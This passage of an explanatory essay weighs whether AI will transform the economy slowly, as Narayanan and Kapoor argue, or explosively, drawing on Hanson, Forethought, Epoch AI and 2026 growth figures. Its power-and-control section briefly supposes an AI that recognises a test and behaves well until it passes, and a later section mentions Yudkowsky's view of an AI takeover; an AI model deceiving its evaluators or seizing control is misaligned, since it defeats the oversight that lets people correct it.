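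A new technology can even increase demand for an older one. The American agricultural census of 1860 noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" as railways spread, because trains carried goods between towns and horses had to carry them the rest of the way. AI could similarly raise demand for people to finish work that it can only partly do. That demand might not last, since engines eventually replaced horses on the short journeys too.

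The comparison with electricity is useful but may understate how quickly AI could be adopted. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their factories, whereas customers can try a new AI model on the computers they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access removes one cause of delay, but think it makes adoption only slightly faster. Unlike electric motors, AI can also help with its own adoption. For example, an AI agent can rewrite a company's old software so that other agents can use it, though it cannot change a licensing law or persuade a hospital to accept liability.

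In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens raises a different objection. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but she still expects AI to transform what it means to be human more than any earlier technology might have. A slow change can be unprecedented, so evidence about the pace of adoption doesn't show that the result will be familiar.

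### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives society many chances to intervene, because AI causes benefits and harms when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. They also think most limits on an AI's power lie outside it, in regulations and in how organisations work, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. This is why their original essay hardly discusses recursive self-improvement.

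Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep control of AI because organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws on the way, its makers would redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. This is a good answer to fears about a careless or over-literal machine, but it is less convincing about one that can recognise a test and behave well until it has passed. They regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. But an AI company can use a model for its own research without first earning the trust of customers or regulators.

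Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about people who use AI to gain power over others. They argue that defending against a superintelligence would require central control of AI, while defending against terrorists, cyberattacks and monopolists requires keeping power from being concentrated. So they oppose "nonproliferation" (restricting who can have powerful AI) and prefer resilience (the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm). For example, they would rather improve email filters than stop models from writing persuasive emails, because a model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud.

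The argument also depends on short lead times. They wrote in May 2026 that the best publicly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier, so restrictions could delay dangerous uses by only a few months. Narayanan adds that restrictions would make any eventual shock more sudden, because society would have had no practice with weaker versions.

In the May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not of danger. They said these were separate arguments and conceded that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case about danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. Many defenders are slow organisations, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

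### Labour is a larger share than manufacturing

Hanson argued that AI could affect a much larger share of the economy than nanotechnology could. He made the comparison in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in the same 2008 IEEE Spectrum special report as Richard Jones's article on nanobots. He expected radical nanotechnology to cut only the cost of manufacturing capital, which he put at less than 10 percent of American GDP. Wages, by contrast, made up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the rest paid for labour indirectly.

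| Share of costs that becomes free | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 15% (all manufacturing) | 1.18 times |
| 67% (wages) | 3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

This calculation uses the same formula as before, so it again assumes fixed proportions. It supports the advocates of rapid change, because labour is a large share of costs. It also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because automating 99 percent of costs rather than 90 percent makes a tenfold difference. A small amount of work that only people can do, or that the law reserves for people, could limit the gains from automating the rest.

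Hanson expected machine workers to bring more than a one-time gain, because companies can copy them far faster than people can be raised and educated, so the workforce itself could grow quickly. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era, and growth accelerated by a factor of 60 to 250 at each of the last two transitions. Another such jump would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, although Hanson's article gives a week to a month. Two transitions are very little evidence for a third. Although Hanson expected nanotechnology to arrive gradually, he thought machine workers could have the economy doubling every year within three years of the first visible change.

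### Leads that need no wide adoption

AI companies have to wait for other people less in research than in any other part of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models have learned most of what the internet can teach them, so each generation must now learn from how people use the previous one. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* offers a possible reply, that developers can improve some abilities, such as programming, in the lab. An AI that became superb at programming might also gain general skills that helped it learn other work with little feedback.

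The evidence since then favours the reply, at least for research on AI itself. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They had conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it was achieved. A year later METR tentatively credited AI with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which did not require hospitals or courts to change. People still guide the process there, so it is not yet recursive self-improvement, but it is harder to argue that recursive self-improvement can be left out.

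A military lead might not need wide adoption either. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power when nuclear energy contributed nothing to the civilian economy. A state could likewise use AI for cyberattacks or weapons design long before most of its businesses had learned to use it. But an army is also a large organisation that has to adapt. In 1940 France and Britain together had at least as many tanks as Germany, but Germany had done more to train and organise its armoured divisions to fight as a unit. New weapons would give an advantage sooner if they fit existing methods than if they required new methods.

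### Robots that build robots

A large supply of AI workers would still need machines and materials to change the physical world. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, describes how this might happen in three stages. At first AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling perhaps once a year with roughly present-day physical technology. In the last stage, nanotechnology shortens the doubling time to days or weeks. A thousandfold increase requires ten doublings, which would take ten years at one doubling a year but ten weeks at one a week.

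In this sequence, an assembler comes at the end of an industrial boom rather than starting one. Robot factories would already have made goods cheap, so by Hanson's reasoning about prior costs, the first self-copying nanofactory would have a smaller cost advantage. It could still have a large speed advantage if it doubled in a week while its competitors needed a year.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that automating AI research could plausibly make AI much better very quickly, but objects that almost nobody has estimated how hard it would be for such an AI to develop particular technologies. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's expectation that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop technologies like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. That expectation assumes that the main obstacle is a shortage of very good workers. The often-cited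 fact that fruit fly populations can double in days shows only that some physical things can multiply quickly.

Epoch AI proposes a more careful method. Researchers would define one technology exactly, specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can use, and then estimate how long it would take. This is Drexler's exploratory engineering with assumptions about AI added. Epoch AI knew of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double within weeks. His result assumes the robots already exist. Today's factories would have to build the first ones, and people would have to provide land, mines and permits.

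### Output and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour rose 2.1 percent from a year earlier. That increase was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Growth of 4.3 percent is fast for a rich country, but Christiano's output test requires about 19 percent a year for the whole world.

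Part of the growth came from building and equipping data centres. This spending counts as output when it happens, whether or not the AI that runs there proves useful. Productivity is a better measure of AI's effect on other work, but Narayanan cited estimates of a total gain of less than one percentage point, which might be spread over several years. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide a gain that small.

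The figures also fit competing theories. In May 2026 Thompson pointed to average GDP growth, unemployment below 5 percent and rising wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable, and concluded that AI so far looked like a normal technology. But Yudkowsky expected output to stay near its trend until shortly before an AI took over, so the same figures fit his view too.

Even if a sector doubled every year, its effect on total growth would be hard to see at first. Suppose the sector starts at 1 percent of output and the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year. At constant prices, total growth would be as follows.

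| Year | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 14.7% |
| 6 | 24% |

Growth of 4.3 percent would fall between the rates for the second and third years, but an ordinary boom could also produce it. If the sector kept doubling, the pattern would be unmistakable by the fifth year.

Falling prices could hide the change for longer. Statisticians weight each product by what people pay for it, so something that becomes almost free soon counts for almost nothing. Epoch AI notes that measured growth could even fall in a fully automated economy that was growing explosively in every intuitive sense. A laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research has no sales of that model to report. Statisticians also value most government services at cost, so an army that became far stronger on the same budget would add nothing to measured output.
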